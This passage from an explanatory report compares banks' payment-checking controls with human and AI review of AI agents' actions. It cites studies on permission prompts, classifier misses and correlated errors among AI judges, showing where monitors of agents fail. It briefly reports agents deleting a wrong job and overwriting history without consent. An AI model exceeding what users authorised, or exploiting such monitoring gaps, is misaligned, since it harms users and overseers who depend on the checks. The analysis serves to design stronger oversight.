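| Study | How common the errors were | Share of errors that people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, silent defects | Two of six tasks | 39% |
| Yan, approving every action | Seven of 18 actions | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, worst and best screens | Half of all requests | 45% and 76% |

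People stopped more errors where errors were more common, but the tasks and the people also differed. Dissanayake and colleagues have more direct evidence that vigilance fades. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result is tentative. A useful agent may complete hundreds of correct actions between errors, rather than the single correct task in this comparison.

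### Where the comparison fails

A person reviewing an agent's action may not share the agent's misconception. At Citibank, all three people misunderstood the same field, probably because they used the same software and had the same habits. By contrast, Anthropic describes a user who told an agent to cancel "my job", meaning a task running on shared computers. The agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user knew which job was theirs and could have caught the mistake at once if the approval prompt had named the job clearly.

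This advantage disappears when the reviewer doesn't understand the work. One participant in Dissanayake's study accepted code because he or she understood what it should produce, but not everything it did. The study's six beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and its seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, though both groups were small. A treasurer could check an agent's subtraction but might be no better than the agent at predicting what Flexcube would do with three fields.

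Agents also produce far more requests than a payments clerk does. Anthropic estimates that developers have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to permission prompts, often while they are busy with something else. The median decision took 33 seconds with the best of the four approval screens, and at that rate 200 prompts would take almost two hours. A bank can hire more checkers when the queue grows, but an agent's user usually has no colleague to share the prompts with.

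A bank can sort payments by amount and give the largest ones more attention. An AI agent's commands have no equivalent number. Their length is not a reliable guide to the harm they can do, since a short command can delete a company's database. Someone has to predict what a command will do before deciding whether a person should review it, and that prediction can be wrong.

Some of an agent's mistakes are easier to reverse than a payment. Among the reports for which Zhong and colleagues knew the outcome, 31% of the harm was easy to undo, 29% took substantial effort to undo and 40% was permanent. They built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen and accepted their effects, so the user can review one result at the end instead of many commands beforehand. Actions that could leak a password or complete a bank transfer would still need a check in advance.

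Errors by agents may also be less independent than errors by clerks. If thousands of companies use the same AI model, a misreading of one invoice format could produce the same wrong payment at many of them, but a reviewer at one company would see only that company's request. Davidovic and Tourpe list correlated behaviour among agents as a possible risk to the whole payment system.

### The case for keeping a human approver

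The user often knows something that no other reviewer can find out, such as whether they meant to allow an action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined for its earlier post, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up" some work but had not agreed to overwrite its history. The classifier missed 17% of the 52 real cases in that test, and asking the user about those actions could have prevented some of the harm.

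Having a person approve actions is also much better than having no check. Anthropic's testers rejected 143 commands, all of which would have run without a person or classifier checking the agent. Yan's participants blocked more than half of the unrequested actions when the prompts were clear.

Fewer, better-timed requests can even save work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) compared asking people to confirm an agent's work only at the end with asking them at intermediate points. Their method chose the points by weighing the time each check would take against the time needed to redo work after an error. Of the 48 participants, 81% preferred the intermediate checks, which cut task time by 13.5%. In an earlier interview for the study, one person said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step.

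Although Anthropic made its classifier the default, it recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. Its earlier post said the classifier was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on such systems. The advice is more credible because the company had a commercial reason to say the opposite.

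The advice is compatible with the 13.6% figure, because the experiment tested people answering routine prompts during a coding session, not people who had set aside time for one important decision. No experiment here measured how many errors people catch when they do set aside time. But a treasurer who receives a single prompt, just before €12 million leaves the account, has time to open the invoice and redo the subtraction, and is less likely to have already approved many other prompts that morning.

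## Checks that do not repeat the first person's view

A treasurer who opens the invoice before approving a €12 million payment can check it against a document the AI agent did not write. Banks can build similar comparisons into their payment systems, using the customer's letter, the customer's earlier payments or the cash that has arrived.

### Typing the payment in again

A bank can make the usual check blind by hiding part of the maker's entry until the checker has retyped it. Some payment software already has this option. Oracle's *Indicating Values to be Rekeyed during Authorization*, a manual page for lending software, describes a setting that makes the authoriser enter chosen values before seeing the rest of the loan. Microsoft's *Changing Fields to Be Rekeyed* describes a similar step for correcting messages on SWIFT, the network that carries payment instructions between banks. The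 software empties certain fields and the verifier has to fill them in.

In both products the bank chooses which fields the checker retypes, and a poor choice makes the check nearly useless. Oracle says the setting is meant to ensure that the authoriser has opened the right loan, which might require only a reference number. For payments, the checker should retype the amount, currency and account number from the customer's instruction, because a checker who has only the maker's summary will copy any mistake in it.

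Retyping three fields probably takes less than a minute, and the evidence for it is fairly good. Students who entered data twice left far fewer errors than those who compared it by eye. Retyping catches slips but does not catch shared misreadings like the one at Citibank.

### Limits and comparisons

A hard limit, which nobody can click past, costs little to run, but choosing the right level is difficult. After the mistaken share sale of 2022, Citigroup's London broker introduced a limit of $4 billion per basket, according to the FCA. That is 69 times the $58 million the trader meant to sell. A trader who typed one zero too many would create a basket of $580 million, well below the limit.

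The London desk already had a $2 billion limit on each order within a basket. That limit and another on the number of shares blocked 58 of the 349 orders, but the other 291 went through. A large payment split into smaller amounts can pass a limit in the same way. Citibank's mistaken payment of principal averaged about $2.8 million per lender, so only a limit on the total could have caught it.

Limits also go out of date. In March 2020, when markets were volatile, Citigroup's staff raised the threshold for suspending a trade from a 5% price movement to 15%. Nobody reviewed the new setting until after the 2022 error.

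Comparing a payment with the customer's history allows a narrower range. If a company has paid a shipyard 20 times, always in euros and never more than €15 million, software can flag a payment of €120 million or one in dollars. A new payee has no history to compare, and the software will flag some legitimate payments, such as when the company buys a ship. Published accounts of large payment errors don't show how many mistakes or false alarms a bank should expect from this method.

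Comparing a payment with the bank's own holdings should produce fewer false alarms, because nobody can properly pay out more than they have. Bithumb's payout of 620,000 bitcoin would have failed this test even against a day-old balance. Asia Business Daily reports that the exchange had to buy bitcoin elsewhere to cover the coins that customers had sold. The test is much weaker at a large bank, because it holds enough to cover most mistaken payments.

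### Following the money

Software adds up all the money that will leave the bank for one transaction and holds the payments if the total exceeds what the customer has supplied plus any credit the bank has agreed to give.

This comparison would have exposed the shared misreading in the Revlon case. It doesn't detect a wrong account number, or a wrong amount that the customer's balance covers. The bank has to connect the systems that record incoming money with those that send it out, and someone has to investigate when a customer's money is merely late. The evidence comes mainly from the Revlon case, where hindsight makes the right comparison easy to choose.

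A cheaper version shows the approver the total, for example "€12 million will leave the bank today for the shipyard's account". The software has to calculate the total after applying the settings, or the screen will repeat the maker's mistake. Clearer screens reduced unsafe approvals in the experiments with AI agents, but Citigroup's trader clicked "OK" on a total of $196 billion.

Asking the approver to type the total before seeing it might prevent that. Fratta would presumably have typed about $7.8 million, which would not have matched the $902 million waiting to go. He misunderstood the settings, but he knew how much money was supposed to leave the bank. This suggestion is untested.

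### Waiting, and checking afterwards

A bank can also hold unusual payments for an hour or overnight, which leaves time to phone the customer. The delay does not catch errors by itself. If the team had held the Revlon wires overnight and then looked at the same screen again, they would probably still have released them, because they were still misreading the settings the next morning.

In a staged release, the bank sends part of the money and holds the rest until someone confirms that the first part was right. The 2022 share sale worked a little like this by accident. Citigroup's software spread the orders over the day, so the firm had sold only $1.4 billion of the $189 billion when the trader cancelled. Automatic controls had also suspended orders worth $163 billion. For a payment, a bank could send €1 to a new account and ask the shipyard to confirm that it arrived. This test would catch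 a wrong account number but not a wrong amount.

Same-day reconciliation against customers' instructions catches more kinds of error than any of these checks, including misreadings that both people share, but only after the money has gone. Three South Korean exchanges that reconciled once a day had until May to start doing so every five minutes, 채 (2026) reports in *하루 한 번 대사하던 거래소 3곳, 5월까지 5분 단위로*. The Financial Supervisory Service returned to Bithumb in July to see whether its system had improved, according to 임.

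Faster detection is only part of the remedy. If a five-minute check had found Bithumb's error but the exchange had still taken 20 minutes to respond, customers would have had up to 25 minutes to sell. The Bank of Korea therefore had good reason to suggest considering automatic "circuit breakers", which block abnormal orders or halt trading when prices move suddenly.

Five-minute checks are also easier for an exchange than for a bank, because an exchange can read its bitcoin balance from the blockchain at any time, while a bank has to wait for statements from other banks. A bank that reconciles too early will find many differences that are only payments in transit.

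### Testing reviewers and asking them less

A bank that plants fake erroneous payments as tests has to remove them before release. It should also tell each checker which ones they caught, since the prospect of individual feedback kept people careful in the Berlin experiments.

The tests also measure the detection rate, but slowly. If one payment in 1,500 is a test and a checker handles 100 payments a day, collecting 100 results for that checker takes about six years. Even then, a checker who catches 90 of the 100 errors could have a true detection rate from about 82% to 95%. If one payment in 100 were a test, collecting 100 results would take about five months, but checkers would spend more time on fake payments and the bank would run a greater risk of releasing one.

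A mistyped amount is the easiest error to plant, but a bank might learn more from a wrongly configured entry. If someone who had read Citibank's manual had prepared a test roll-up with only the PRINCIPAL field set, all three reviewers would probably have approved it, and the bank would have discovered their misreading without losing any money.

Checkers may also catch more errors if they have fewer payments to review. Suppose 10,000 payments contain 10 errors, and checkers who review every payment catch six. Software then releases the routine payments and sends checkers only 500, including nine of the 10 wrong ones. Checkers now have 20 times as long for each payment, and about one in 56 is wrong instead of one in 1,000. If they catch 80% of the errors they see, they stop about seven. But if the software sends them only seven of the wrong payments, the same catch rate stops between five and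 six, slightly fewer than when they reviewed every payment.

Developers of AI agents have been slow to choose their requests this way. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen asked users to approve actions as they came up, and none adjusted its requests to the risk of the action. Some products offer an "always allow" button, which reduces the number of prompts. But each click widens what the agent may do, and the researchers found no systematic way to narrow it again.

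### Three errors in the shipyard payment

Suppose the bank refuses any payment above €50 million. The Hamburg shipping company has never paid the shipyard more than €15 million and has always paid in euros.

If the maker types €120 million instead of €12 million, almost every check works. A checker who retypes the amount from the letter gets a different figure. The hard limit blocks the payment, although it would allow a mistyped €21 million. A comparison with the customer's past payments flags the amount, and the €12 million in the company's account cannot cover it. An approver who sees that €120 million is about to leave the bank has a good chance of noticing the error, and a delay for unusual amounts would leave time to phone the treasurer. Reconciliation would find the error, but too late to stop the payment.

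Now suppose the maker enters 12 million US dollars. At $1.15 to the euro, that is about €10.4 million, so the payment is below the limit and the company can afford it. Retyping catches the mistake only if the checker has to enter the currency as well as the amount. Checking the customer's history works better, because the shipyard has always received euros, and the change of currency could also trigger a delay. An approver could easily misread "USD 12,000,000" on the screen, but would have a better chance of noticing a converted total of €10.4 million. Reconciliation against the letter should reveal the difference later. A wrong unit can also produce an enormous error, as it did at Bithumb, and a limit works well against errors of that size.

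In the third case, the bank means to set €12 million aside in an internal account until 3 March, when the company will supply the money. A wrong setting sends it to the shipyard at once. The amount, currency and account number are all correct, so retyping them does not reveal the error. The hard limit does not stop the payment because €12 million is a normal sum for this customer, and a limit low enough to stop it would also block the company's genuine payments. Nothing in the customer's history looks odd, so the payment is not delayed.

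Matching the payment to cash received would stop it, because the company's money has not arrived. If the company had paid early, the payment would pass that check too. A screen showing that €12 million will leave today could still alert an approver who expects nothing to leave. Otherwise, the bank would not find the error until reconciliation. Citibank's loan business could not have relied on a size limit either, because it had to be able to send $900 million whenever a borrower repaid a loan that large.

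Planting test errors and sending reviewers fewer requests do not themselves stop a particular payment. These measures should make reviewers more likely to notice the wrong amount or currency, but they would help with the internal entry only if the tests had included a similar one.

### Blocking and delaying genuine payments

Hard limits will sometimes stop a payment that a customer urgently needs. For example, a company buying a competitor may have to send €300 million by noon. The bank can raise the limit for that one payment in advance, after seeing the signed contract or calling the customer on a number it already has, so that whoever lifts the limit has evidence that did not come from the maker. Citigroup's new $4 billion limit also left room for trades like its client's that day, which was worth more than $1 billion. Hard limits are harder to defend where exceptions are common, because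 staff will get used to lifting them and they will work no better than the warnings that the trader overrode.

Holding €12 million for a day costs only about €1,000 in interest at 3% a year, but missing a settlement deadline can put a customer in default. Software can make these comparisons in seconds and hold only the payments that fail them, so most payments need not wait. Revlon's interest was due to go out on 11 August, and holding everything until morning might have made it late. Citibank could have released the $7.8 million of interest and held the principal, which no lender was expecting, if its software could separate the two.

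### Using one AI model to check another

An AI model can review payments continuously without tiring. However, research since 2025 suggests that different companies' models make considerably overlapping mistakes, so a bank that uses one company's model to prepare payments and another's to check them may still miss errors.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models in a set of 71 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set, of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but accurate models tended to share errors even when they came from different companies.

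These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not the chance that a second model misses the first one's error. A model that gets the answer right can still correct the other. But when two models make the same mistake, a bank that compares their answers sees agreement and has no reason to look further.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models using a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy, and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. When nine models graded other models' answers, they favoured models that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy. One grader marked 71% of a smaller related model's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from a more accurate model made by another company. Both studies measured similarity mainly with multiple-choice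 questions, and newer models have since overtaken the ones they tested.

The newer models share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, to choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the errors always coincide. The researchers estimate how many independent judges would provide as much information as n correlated ones:

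n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

For these three models, that gives 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4.

A vote among many models does not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but it was often outvoted.

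The evidence closest to payment approval comes from checks on AI agents' actions. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested several checks on 560 actions that an agent should not take. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their misses had been independent, both judges would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. When one judge was paired with a fixed list of rules, both checks missed only 1.3%, about what independence predicts, even though the rules alone missed 13.4%.

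The second judge caught about half of what the first one missed, while the rules caught nearly nine-tenths. In Swain and Guttmann's terms, the second judge automatically repeated the first one's miss about 43% of the time, slightly below their level for high dependence. Some of this overlap probably arose because certain actions are hard for any model to judge. Nobody was trying to evade the checks, and the rules suited some actions better than others, missing 53% of those in a collection they were not designed for.

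A second model can still be worth using. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviews of 30 documents and programs containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had produced the work found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the different model, so the improvement may have come from the different model's ability rather than from using two different models.

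*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that ability mattered in programming tasks. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed programs by Codex GPT-5.5, the share that worked rose from 71.6% to 89.7%. When the researchers swapped the roles, it fell from 91.4% to 82.8%, because the reviewer could rewrite the programs and broke some that had worked. A model that can only approve or reject payments could not introduce errors by rewriting them, though it could delay correct ones. Having Claude review the programs raised the average cost per task from $0.19 to $0.44 and the time from 39 to 112 seconds, which would hardly matter for a payment of €12 million.

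Longer work is harder to review. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested whether six leading models could find the step where an agent went wrong. Their accuracy fell from 63.2% on short scientific tasks to at most 26.8% on long programming tasks. Some models raised too many false alarms, and others missed too many real failures.

When one model checks another's payment, giving the second model different information will probably help more than choosing a model from a different developer. The second model could work out the amount from the treasurer's letter alone, and software could compare its answer with the first model's form. Both models might still overlook the deposit and arrive at €12.4 million. Comparing that amount with the company's cash balance would catch the error if the account held only €12 million.

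Hossain, Yousefi and Lim recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that models share. A bank could give both models several hundred old payments, some with planted errors, and count how many of the erroneous payments both models approve.
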